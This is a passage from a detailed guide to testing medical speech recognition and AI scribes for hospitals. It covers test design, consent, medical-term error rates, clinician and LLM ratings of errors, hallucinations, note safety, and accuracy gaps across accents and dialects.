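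PriMock57 is a good model for an acted test set. Babylon, a telemedicine company, hired seven clinicians and 57 people to play patients. Each patient studied a card listing a complaint, symptoms, medical history and medications, then had a consultation of about ten minutes over the company's software. The patients spoke from an office with background noise. The recordings took five days to make and total 8 hours and 38 minutes.

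Acted consultations avoid most privacy problems and let a hospital include rare drugs and awkward situations. But most of PriMock57's participants were between 25 and 45, and the patients were pretending to be ill. The software also recorded each side on a separate channel, so neither voice obscures the other. A tester can mix the channels into one file to restore the overlap and make diarization necessary, then use the separate channels to check who spoke. The recordings have been public since 2022, so a developer may have trained on them.

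Reading real transcripts aloud preserves what people say in a consultation but loses most of the interruptions, mumbling and movement. A hospital making its final choice between products needs to test them on real consultations recorded with the equipment it plans to use.

### Choosing the consultations

The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Ambient Listening* (2025) recommends products that their developers or users have validated with many clinicians, in several specialties and settings. A hospital's own test should cover a similar range on a smaller scale. Chiu and colleagues took 64 of their 100 test visits from eight areas of medicine that interested them and the rest from elsewhere. Their WERs for those eight areas ranged from 17.8% in diabetes to 25.4% in oncology, so a test in one clinic may not predict the result in another.

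Within each clinic, taking consecutive consultations is safer than letting someone choose them, since people tend to pick recordings that sound good. Poor recordings should stay in if the scribe would have had to deal with them. Notes on the speakers' roles, the number of people in the room and the sound quality let a tester see whether a bad score comes from one noisy room. *Quality of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) logs the signal-to-noise ratio for Polish consultations. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Home Healthcare Settings* (Yu, Vergez and colleagues, 2025), staff rated clarity as low, medium or high.

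### Consent

A patient who agrees to a scribe hasn't necessarily agreed to let the hospital keep the audio and send it to several vendors. In Miner and colleagues' study, patients and therapists had given written consent for the original trial, and an ethics board reviewed the later use of the recordings. Patients and clinicians interviewed for *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* named data security and legal liability among the risks. The hospital therefore needs consent from the patient and any relatives in the room, and the consent form should state who will hear the recording, which companies will receive it and when the hospital will delete it.

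People who refuse to be recorded may differ from those who agree, for example because they want to discuss something private. The hospital should count refusals in each clinic to know which consultations are missing from the test.

When names and other personal details are replaced with tags in the reference transcript, the tags count as errors if they are left in for scoring. A tester can avoid this by cutting the same passage from the audio, the reference and the output. Chiu and colleagues' suppliers silenced personal details in the audio and put a tag in the transcript, and the team then dropped every turn with a tag.

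### Reference transcripts

Transcribers should write down every word and sound, including "mm-hm", and label the speaker, as Miner and colleagues' transcribers did. They will catch more overlapping speech if they can listen to each speaker on a separate channel, as the transcribers for PriMock57 could.

Transcribers should also mark what they can't hear. Chiu and colleagues found that transcribers had filled in short words, such as the "I" in "I had blood work", whether or not they were audible. If a system leaves out an inaudible word that the transcriber filled in, the omission counts as an error even though the system's output matches the recording.

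Correcting an AI draft takes less time than writing a reference transcript from scratch. Ellis and colleagues had Google's Gemini transcribe 21 real telephone calls with patients, and people then corrected the text. The draft should come from an engine that isn't being tested, because the correctors may miss some of its mistakes, which would then be counted as correct.

Accurate timestamps matter if the software scores each turn separately. The timestamps in Chiu and colleagues' data were often off by seconds. With the original timestamps, one type of model had a WER of 40%. Realigning the text with the sound lowered this to 27.5%, and a more thorough method lowered it to 20.1%, though some of the gain came from training on better data. Ellis and colleagues also had trouble pairing turns, because each engine split the conversation differently. Scoring each speaker's whole text, as cpWER does,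 avoids most of these problems.

### How many recordings

The number depends on how much the WER varies from one consultation to the next. In Miner and colleagues' therapy sessions, the standard deviation (SD) was 12 percentage points. For a 95% confidence interval of a given margin around the average WER, the number of recordings is roughly:

n = (1.96 × SD / margin)²

Comparing two systems on the same recordings takes fewer recordings, because the difference between their scores varies less than the scores themselves. If both systems have a standard deviation (SD) of 12 and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the SD of the difference is 12 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) = 5.37. The 0.9 is an assumption, and a pilot with 15 or 20 recordings would give a better estimate.

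| Margin | Recordings to measure one system | Recordings to compare two |
|---|---|---|
| ±3 points | 62 | 13 |
| ±2 points | 139 | 28 |
| ±1 point | 554 | 111 |

The formula works badly for very small samples, especially when a few consultations have extreme error rates, so 13 is too few in practice. It also assumes a different clinician in each recording. A sensible start for a hospital would be about 60 consultations from nearly as many clinicians. This would give a margin of about 3 points on each system's WER and 1.4 points on the difference between two systems. The software costs less than the rest of the test. Tran, Latif and colleagues paid Google $33 and Amazon $73 for 975 minutes of audio, equivalent to more than 60 15-minute consultations.

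Sixty consultations are too few to measure errors on rare events precisely. Tran, Latif and colleagues found about two clinically relevant sounds per visit, and the visits averaged 27 minutes. At that rate, 60 ten-minute consultations would contain about 47. If a system got 20% of them wrong, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The acted questions and answers can supply more examples, as long as the tester scores them separately from the real consultations.

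## Weighing errors by their medical importance

WER counts a missing "the" and a wrong drug name as one error each. The quickest way to correct for this is to count only errors on medical terms. Having clinicians rate the errors takes longer but also covers errors on ordinary words, such as a missing "no". Checking the finished notes shows which errors end up in the patient's record.

### Counting errors on medical terms

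A medical-term error rate is a WER restricted to a list of words and phrases:

medical-term error rate = errors on listed terms / listed terms in the reference transcript

An error rate for medical terms depends on which terms count as medical. Most testers use named-entity recognition software to pick out terms such as drugs and diseases in each transcript. Updating that software can change the error rate even when the transcripts stay the same.

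Behling's MedWER uses a fixed list instead. It has 19,373 entries, drawn from two Canadian drug databases and the American diagnosis codes, and covers drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The software works like this:

1. Normalize the reference transcript and the system output with Whisper's normalizer.
2. Go through each text from left to right, keep the longest listed term at each position and discard everything else.
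3. Align the terms that remain and count the errors, as for an ordinary WER.
4. Add up the errors from all utterances and divide by the number of listed terms in the references.

A phrase counts as one term. If a patient takes insulin glargine, which acts slowly, and the system writes "insulin lispro", which acts fast, that is one error. A word-by-word count would mark "insulin" as correct.

In the Celexa example, both outputs had a WER of 33%. If the list contains Celexa and Celebrex but no other word in the sentence, the output with "Celebrex" has a medical-term error rate of 100%, and the one that kept "Celexa" has 0%. This measure clearly improves on WER, but it ignores the change from "no" to "now". A third output, "now I started taking the Celexa two weeks ago", would also score 0%, although it reverses what the patient said.

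Behling tested four small systems on two sets of recordings. One is a test set from the Indian company Eka Care, with accented English and many drug names. The other is the clinicians' side of the acted consultations in PriMock57.

| System | Eka, WER | Eka, medical terms | PriMock57, WER | PriMock57, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
| Moonshine base, compressed | 24.1% | 34.4% | 22.7% | 26.9% |
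| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

The general-purpose systems did 4 to 10 points worse on medical terms than on words overall. MedASR, a model trained for doctors' dictation, did much better than the others on Eka's medical terms. On PriMock57, it did about as well as the others on medical terms, but its overall WER was more than twice Whisper's. A buyer who looked only at the last column would not notice that MedASR transcribes conversation poorly.

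Compression raised Moonshine's WER on Eka by 1.8 points and its error rate on medical terms by 3.8 points. On PriMock57, WER rose more than the error rate on medical terms, so compression doesn't always affect medical terms most.

Medical terms are rare in conversation. They make up 2.7% of the words in the PriMock57 test, or 1,270 terms in 57 consultations, so the margin of error on each system's rate is about 2.8 points. Only one of the six pairs of systems differed reliably on PriMock57, compared with five on Eka. A hospital comparing products on medical terms therefore needs more recordings than it would for WER alone.

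### What a term list misses

If a drug isn't on the list, errors on its name don't count. Behling checked the list against the drugs that British Columbia's public drug plan covers and, after removing truncated and abbreviated entries, found that the list included 79% of the generic names. Eka's recordings were a harder test because people had marked every medical expression in them, including Indian brand names and advice to patients. Almost everything that matched the list was medical, but the matches covered only 20% of what people had marked. The list also has no separate vocabulary for laboratory tests or bacteria, because Behling found no suitable source with a licence that allowed republication.

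Error rates based on different term lists aren't comparable. When Behling let named-entity recognition software choose the terms, MedASR's error rate on Eka rose from 18.6% to 28.5%, even though the transcripts were the same. The choice of list did not reverse any statistically reliable ranking, so either list would work for comparing products.

The larger gaps in a medical-term error rate come from ordinary words, such as "no" and "not", that aren't in medical dictionaries. Behling also removed drug strengths listed without a drug name, such as "0.5%", because they would match ordinary numbers, and left out the left and right versions of diagnoses. Yet Atiku and colleagues report that the most common errors in dictated radiology reports were confusing left and right and substituting words, such as "one" for "none". A medical-term error rate would miss most of these errors.

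MedWER accepts other word lists, so a tester could run it a second time with "no", "not", "never", "none", "left" and "right". This score should be reported separately, because these words are far more common than drug names and would dominate a combined score. It can miss errors in long utterances, because the software discards the surrounding words before aligning. If a system drops a "no" at the start and inserts one at the end, the two errors cancel out. Someone should check each dose by hand, together with its drug.

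Behling works for Nordis Tech, which sells medical dictation software and uses MedWER to evaluate it. The scoring software and the list are public, so other testers can reproduce the scores.

### Asking clinicians which errors matter

Ellis and colleagues had two eye doctors rate 298 patient utterances in which the system output differed from the reference. Of these, 123 came from real calls that Dora, an AI telephone agent, made to patients after cataract surgery, and were transcribed by Google's Chirp. The other 175 came from 21 PriMock57 consultations and were transcribed by Deepgram's Nova-3.

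The doctors saw the preceding exchange and both versions of the utterance. They then judged whether someone who read only the system output would understand the patient's condition differently:

| Label | Effect on the doctor's understanding | Example from the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "just a bit gritty" becomes "just bit gritty that's all" |
| 1 | Changed, with minimal clinical impact | An occasional smoker who doesn't vape seems to vape too |
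| 2 | Changed, with significant clinical impact | "It's not painful, just a bit gritty" becomes "it's painful" |

The doctors gave the same label to 79% of the utterances. That sounds high, but most of the utterances were harmless, so two people who often choose 0 would agree fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

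Suppose both doctors label 70% of utterances 0, 15% of them 1 and 15% of them 2. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.70² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 53.5% of utterances. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With an observed agreement of 79%, it would be (0.79 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = 0.55. The actual kappa was 0.54, so the doctors achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

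Most of the disagreements were between 0 and 1. The two doctors met to settle them, and the results below use the agreed labels.

### Do text measures track the ratings?

Ellis and colleagues dropped 20 utterances that differed from the reference only in fillers, then compared the labels with 28 automatic measures using Kendall's tau, which reflects how often a measure and the doctors rank pairs of utterances in the same order. A tau of 0 means no relationship. The maximum is 1, but even an excellent measure would probably score lower here because so many utterances share a label.

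| Measure | What it compares | Tau, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Sequences of up to four words | 0.13 |
| WER | Words | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | Meanings of words in context | 0.23 |
| Clinical BLEURT | Overall quality, as judged by a model tuned on medical notes | 0.38 |
| Smallest inference model | Whether each text implies the other | 0.42 |

WER rose with severity, averaging about 15 points higher for utterances with significant impact than for harmless ones, but the two groups overlapped a lot. In one PriMock57 consultation, a doctor asks a patient with shallow breathing whether their throat is closing up. The patient answers, with some hesitations, "Not throat, but I can definitely feel something in the lips", and the system transcribes "not throat" as "not so". The WER is only 12%, but the doctors rated the error significant because a closing throat would be an emergency.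 Another patient says they have "been feeling fine", which the system transcribes as "it's sitting fine". The WER is 33%, but the doctors rated the error harmless. The harmless error scored worse on all 28 measures.

Researchers had already tried to build medical meaning into an automatic score. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, then matches the words in one text with the most similar words in the other. In 2023, Shor and colleagues introduced a medical version, Clinical BERTScore. According to Ellis and colleagues, it reflected clinicians' preferences better than WER did, but on specialized, non-conversational speech.

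Ellis and colleagues didn't run Clinical BERTScore, so their results don't show how it would do on a consultation. Ordinary BERTScore gave "not so" a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. Medical tuning made little difference to BLEURT, a similar measure, with a tau of 0.38 for the clinical version and 0.37 for the original. Similarity of meaning may be the wrong thing to measure, since "some pain" and "no pain" are similar in almost every respect but differ on the medically important point of whether the patient has pain.

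### How far the result reaches

The study is good evidence that WER can't identify the dangerous errors among utterances with transcription errors. It is much weaker evidence about whole systems, because it left out every perfect transcript and added extra PriMock57 utterances with a WER of at least 40%, which brought the average WER to 51%. Perfect transcripts have a WER of zero and no clinical impact, so including them would have made WER look like a better guide to clinical impact.

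A system with a WER of 10% is still likely to be safer than one with 30%. If one in ten faulty utterances has a significant impact, a system that gets 300 of 1,000 utterances wrong makes 30 significant errors, and one that gets 100 wrong makes 10. WER becomes unreliable when two systems have similar scores, or when one of them makes more dangerous kinds of error.

The sample is also small, with 42 conversations, and two eye doctors rated the general practice consultations as well as the eye calls. Each set of recordings went through only one ASR system, so the study can't show whether Chirp's errors are more dangerous than Nova-3's. Six of the ten authors work for Ufonia, which makes Dora and would benefit from a cheap way to show that the agent is safe. The team has published its code and the PriMock57 ratings, so outsiders can check more than half of the data, but the team can't share the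 Dora calls.

### Using a language model as the judge

Clinicians can't rate every error in a large test, so Ellis and colleagues built an LLM judge by prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to assign the same labels. Software repeatedly rewrote the prompt, using 248 of the rated utterances to develop and compare versions. Labelling a significant error harmless carried the heaviest penalty.

On the remaining 50 utterances, the judge matched the agreed label 45 times, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 82% to 96%. Its kappa was 0.82. The doctors' original ratings matched the agreed labels 94% and 80% of the time, but the doctors had an advantage because they set those labels themselves.

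The judge agreed with one doctor about as well as the two doctors agreed with each other (a kappa of about 0.50 in both cases) and better with the other doctor (0.71). It was roughly as consistent as another clinician, but the test utterances came from the same set of conversations it was tuned on. Nobody has shown that it works as well at a different clinic or with a different ASR system.

The choice of model matters a great deal. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average kappa of 0.79 over five runs, GPT-5 had 0.46 and the small Llama 3.1 8B had 0.14. The prompt was written for Gemini, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. Newer models have since replaced all three, and a hospital that uses a newer model should first compare its labels with a few hundred clinician ratings. The model can then sort the errors, and clinicians can rate all those it flags and a random sample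 of the rest.

### Text that nobody said

Rating patient utterances can miss hallucinations, because invented text may not correspond to any utterance. WER can miss them too. It divides by the number of words in the reference, so it is undefined when nobody speaks.

Hallucination results from how the decoder works. When there is no speech, the audio contains almost no information, so the decoder chooses text based on which words usually occur together. Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that the decoder should stop producing text in this case, and that this is what Whisper does worst.

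The best-known evidence is *Careless Whisper*, which Koenecke and colleagues published in 2024. According to Zolkepli's summary, they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained hallucinations, meaning whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these hallucinations, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or made false associations. This works out to about one harmful hallucination in every 260 clips. Hallucinations were more common with speakers who took longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia.

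That study's results no longer describe current products, but the problem remains. In September 2026, Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on sound without speech. The model wrote words for 62% of clips of room noise, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds. These rates are far above the 1% for the AphasiaBank clips because those clips contained speech.

The rate also depends on the sounds and on what counts as a hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which the same model wrote text for 40% of inputs, often an acknowledgement repeated several times. In a consultation, an invented "okay" after a doctor's question could be mistaken for the patient's answer.

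Other systems also write text for noise, at lower reported rates. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25% of a set of noise files, FunASR for 29%, and the paper's own system for 4.5%. These files were different from Zolkepli's, so the results can't be used to rank the systems against Whisper. None of the tests used recordings from a clinic.

Researchers have reduced the problem in several ways. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut Whisper's hallucinations on non-speech sound by more than 80%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, lowered large-v3's rate from 87% to 27% by adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran. But a system can also avoid hallucinations by writing too little, as Zolkepli's results show:

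| Version of Whisper | Clips of room noise with invented words | Spoken phrases transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version, with non-speech sound in its training | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version | 2.4% | 82.7% |

The last column tests phrases that Whisper tends to output when nobody has said them, this time spoken by a synthetic voice. The Malay version had apparently learned to output less text in general. Zolkepli's training included examples where these phrases were spoken and should be transcribed, and examples where they were not spoken and should be left out. If a product never outputs text during a pause, a clinic should check that it still transcribes a quiet "no" before trusting it.

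Both checks are easy. Staff can record an hour of ventilation, keyboard and blood pressure machine noise in an empty consulting room and count any words that appear in the transcript. The acted yes-or-no answers from the earlier test then show whether the system drops real speech. The recordings with silenced numbers test for a related fault, in which the system fills a gap with a plausible value.

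### From the transcript to the note

Some transcription errors never reach the note, because the LLM corrects them or leaves out that part of the conversation. *Beyond WER* measures how much harm extra transcription errors do by comparing notes from clean and noisy versions of the same audio. The test used 272 acted consultations, about 52 hours of audio. Whisper large-v3 produced the transcripts, and one LLM with fixed settings wrote the notes. GPT-5.2 then graded the notes from 1 to 5 against lists of facts that physicians had checked. A grade of 1 or 2 counted as unsafe.

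| Audio | WER | Unsafe notes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54% | 13.6% |
| Mild background noise | 17.25% | 27.2% |
| Loud background noise | 20.63% | 40.4% |

Mild noise raised the WER by only 0.71 points, but the number of unsafe notes doubled from 37 to 74. An error in a single word or phrase could seriously distort a patient's history. For example, a patient's limit before feeling breathless changed from "three or four flights of stairs" to "three or four steps", and two hours of pain became two days. Checking only a list of drugs and diagnoses would miss both errors. With loud noise, the share of consultations in which at least one medical finding changed from present to absent, or the reverse, rose from 19% to 40%. Background voices were worse still, making two-thirds of the notes unsafe even at the lowest volume.

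The doubling is a rough estimate, because an LLM did the grading and the test covered only one ASR system and one note-writing LLM. Slightly louder noise produced slightly fewer unsafe notes (25.7%), so chance affects which words are lost. LLMs can also respond differently to harmless changes in wording, so some of the new errors may be summarizing errors triggered by such changes in the transcript. Even so, a small change in WER doesn't guarantee a small change in the notes.

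*Beyond WER* also tried a safeguard that required the LLM to support important statements with exact quotations from the transcript. This lowered the share of unsafe notes from 40% to 33% in loud noise. The safeguard can't fully solve the problem, because a hallucinated sentence is in the transcript and can be quoted like any other.

The test didn't count how many transcription errors the LLM repaired. A hospital can do that itself by following each important detail from the reference transcript through the system output to the note:

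| Detail in the system output | Detail in the note | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong or missing | Summarizing error |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Transcription error that spread |
| Wrong | Correct | Repair |
| Wrong | Missing | Unclear, since the LLM might have left it out anyway |

This requires a product that lets the customer see the transcript. If the vendor will also run its note-writing LLM on the reference transcript, the hospital can compare that note with the one written from the speech recognizer's transcript. An error that appears in both is a summarizing error. The LLM's corrections to the transcript are also worth checking, because an LLM that changes an unlikely dose to a common one will sometimes be wrong.

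### What "one note in three" includes

*One note in three* found failures in 31.3% of notes, and transcription is only one source of them. The three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes from the same 142 acted or scripted consultations. Scribes B and C received audio, but scribe A received transcripts, so speech recognition can't have caused A's errors.

| Product | Input | Notes with a verified failure |
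|---|---|---|
| Scribe A | Transcript | 21.3% |
| Scribe B | Audio | 40.4% |
| Scribe C | Audio | 42.3% |

Speech recognition may not explain the gap of about 20 points. The products differ in other ways too, and most of the difference in how many suspected errors were confirmed disappeared under a more lenient standard of review.

Some individual errors are easier to explain. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Scribe A recorded that the thumb splint was applied. The transcript had the right words, so this was a summarizing error. Scribe C changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The names sound alike, which suggests a transcription error, but confirming this would require the product's own transcript. Scribes B and C also described physical examinations in notes from telephone consultations,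 which mishearing is unlikely to explain.

The reported failure rate depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. Two AI models reviewed each suspected error with instructions to reject it if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. On a sample of 115 notes, this process found failures in 27.8%. When one of the same models applied the standard of an informal check before signing, it found failures in 96.5%. Two doctors upheld 32 of 33 confirmed failures, but they also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, so the strict count is probably too low. The team works for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, but has published its prompts and findings.

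A vendor's claim that "95% of notes are error-free" means little unless the vendor defines an error. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of notes in a clinic pilot had no significant errors, though a few had errors that could have caused serious harm. Physicians reviewed their own notes, so the count leaves out any errors they missed.

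LLM judges are less useful for notes than for single utterances, because they often fail to notice missing information. In tests that accompany *One note in three*, they were good at recognizing notes with false additions, but little better than chance at recognizing notes that lacked a fact. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the two versions of this method still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. A person should check whether the note contains the important facts.

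### A scoring sheet

A hospital could combine these measures into a weighted average, but then a good WER could make up for a dangerous number of wrong doses. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes that clinicians define the critical failures before the test, and that a product fail if it exceeds a limit on them, whatever its average score. Nobody has tested this framework yet, and each user has to set the limits, but the principle suits a choice between scribes.

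Here is a sheet for two invented products, with invented limits:

| Measure | Limit | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER on patients' speech | For comparison only | 12% | 15% |
| Medical-term error rate, with the hospital's own drugs added to the list | For comparison only | 16% | 13% |
| Drug names, doses and allergies that are wrong or missing in the transcript | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| "No", "not", "left", "right" and sounds such as "uh-uh" that are wrong or missing | 2% | 4% | 1% |
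| Patient utterances with a significant error, as rated by two clinicians | 1% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Invented passages in an hour of room noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes with a serious transcription error | 1 in 60 | 4 in 60 | 1 in 60 |
| Notes with a serious summarizing error | 2 in 60 | 1 in 60 | 2 in 60 |

Product A has the lower WER but exceeds four limits, so B is the better choice. The two rows for notes also show that A's vendor would have to improve its speech recognition, while B's vendor would have to fix errors that come mostly from its LLM.

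The percentage of utterances with a significant error should be based on all patient utterances in the test, including those transcribed perfectly, which don't need rating. Two clinicians should rate some of the same errors independently. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is low, they need to agree on clearer definitions before rating the rest.

A system may make serious errors even if none appear in a small sample. If none of n notes has a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding none in 60 notes is therefore compatible with a serious error in one note out of 20. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 notes with no serious errors.

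## Accuracy across accents and dialects of English

For *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The versions they tested are out of date, but much of the later work on accents and dialects builds on this study or challenges it.

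There are two ways to state an error gap like this one:

difference = WER of group 2 − WER of group 1

ratio = WER of group 2 / WER of group 1

The difference here is 16 percentage points, or about 16 extra errors in every hundred words. The Black speakers' transcripts had 1.8 times as many errors. A test report should give both the difference and the ratio, because they can move in opposite directions when a system improves.

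### The same phrases from different speakers

The Black speakers' interviews came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which linguists use to study how African Americans speak in different places. The white speakers' interviews came from a similar collection, Voices of California. The team extracted passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee was talking, then chose 2,141 from each collection so that the two sets matched in speakers' age and gender and in passage length.

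The Black speakers' transcripts were also far more likely to be close to useless. The word error rate (WER) was above 50% in 23% of their passages, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'. The average WER was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

The team first checked whether wording caused the gap. The vocabulary of Google's system included at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of the words the white speakers used, so missing vocabulary could not explain it. The Black speakers' transcripts were slightly easier overall for the language model GPT-2 to predict, though "he a pastor" was much harder to predict than "he's a pastor".

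The team then found 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said in identical words:

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 points | 2.3 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 points | 2.1 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 points | 2.3 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 points | 1.5 |
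| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 points | 1.9 |

Because the words were the same, the gap must come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation and rhythm, probably because they were trained on too few recordings of Black speakers. But each phrase came from its original interview, so differences in microphones and rooms may also contribute to the gap.

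### Dialect or recording quality?

Black Americans use the features of African American English to very different degrees. Koenecke and colleagues had a linguist count these features in 150 passages and divided the count by the number of words, which gives a measure called dialect density. The sites with the highest density also had the highest error rates:

| Site | Speakers | Recording | Dialect density | Median WER |
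|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 2004, cassette | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 2016, digital | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 2016, digital | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 2014, digital | not measured | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 2017, digital | not measured | 15% |

Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, object that the source of a recording may explain part of the gap, a problem they call confounding by provenance. If the speakers with the strongest dialect also have the worst recordings, you can't tell from a high WER whether the dialect or the recording quality caused the errors. Matching speakers by age and gender doesn't remove this confounding.

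The gap remains when Princeville, the site recorded on cassette, is excluded. Washington's median error rate is still 13 to 16 points higher than those at the two Californian sites, so the cassettes can't fully explain the gap. Digital recordings also differ in clarity, though. Transcribers had marked something as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL passages, compared with 11% of the Californian ones. Rochester's speakers used fewer dialect features, but their recordings may also have been clearer, so either could explain the site's low error rate.

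The reference transcripts came with the two collections, so differences in transcription style may also have affected the size of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues standardized spellings and removed fillers, which should have reduced this problem but may not have eliminated it.

It is therefore fairly certain that these systems did worse on many Black speakers, but the exact size of the gap is less certain. The interviewees also weren't speaking as patients. *Decoding disparities* compares recognition accuracy for Black and white patients in home care.

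### Four ethnic groups in one region

A better test would record every group in the same region, in the same way and with the same words. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, come close to this with recordings from Washington State. The 16 speakers were African American, Caucasian American, ChicanX (of Mexican descent) or Yakama (a Native American people), with two men and two women in each group. They read single words inside the sentence "write ___ today". The team ran four commercial systems on about four hours of this speech in 2022:

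| System | Caucasian American | African American | ChicanX | Yakama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |
| Mean | 15% | 20% | 23% | 21% |

A gap remains when region, wording and recording practice are similar, which partly answers the objection about where the recordings came from. The ratio of error rates between African American and Caucasian speakers is 1.3, compared with 1.8 in 2020. Recording quality did not necessarily cause the rest of the earlier gap, because people also pronounce words more carefully when they read a list than in conversation. With four people per group, one unusual speaker could also shift a result noticeably.

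The choice of system mattered more than the average gap between groups. Amazon's WER for ChicanX speakers, its worst group, was lower than any other system's WER for its best group. IBM had no gap between African American and Caucasian speakers, but only because its WER was high for both. Choosing the system with the smallest gap between those two groups would have meant choosing IBM, even though Amazon had a lower WER for every group.

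Scott and colleagues attribute the greater number of errors on African American speech to particular vowel pronunciations, such as pronouncing "caught" differently from "cot", which many Americans pronounce alike. Their counts give this little support. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on African American speech and 1,218 on Caucasian speech, a difference of 636. Only 13 of the errors on African American speech and 10 of those on Caucasian speech coincided with one of the three features they list in detail, too few to explain the difference. Some of the individual errors would still matter in a clinic, such as "next" transcribed as "neck".

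### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap between accents is closing without any special effort as ASR improves. It covered 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, including several versions of Whisper, NVIDIA's Canary Qwen and Google's Chirp 3. It used eight sets of recordings that developers had not used to evaluate these systems. In each set, it compared a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER.

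The average gap over the whole period ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*. The team then calculated how closely the size of the gap followed the order of release. The gap shrank significantly in only two of the eight sets:

- In one set of second-language speech, even the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points.
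- In the set from Britain and Ireland, the gap shrank over the full period but grew with each of the last four releases. The newest system was back at the average of 9 points.

This is good evidence that the gap doesn't close reliably, but weaker evidence that it isn't closing at all. With 16 systems, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or stronger to reach significance, so the test could miss a modest improvement. The newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, was built to cover more than 1,600 languages, so its weak results don't mean the best English systems got worse. The gap is also larger than a typical speaker would experience, because it is based on the worst-recognized accent in each set.

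Some of the study's comparisons are also weak. All the Irish speakers were men, and in the only set of unscripted speech, the American baseline was a single recording of one of the researchers. None of the sets contains African American English, so the study doesn't show whether the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found has changed.

The more useful result for a buyer concerns newer systems that do worse than older ones. Metzger and colleagues took every pair in which the later system had a higher WER than the earlier one and averaged the increases:

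| Recordings | Weakest accent | Average increase | Average increase, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Short sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Sentences from books | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Unscripted picture story | Korean | 9.8 points | 7.5 points |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
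| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Britain and Ireland | Irish | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| One fixed paragraph | Korean | 11.7 points | 11.6 points |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. Part of the pattern is expected, since an accent with a high WER has more room to rise or fall. Even so, the WER on one list for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 points between Whisper Large v2 and Meta's MMS, which came out five months later.

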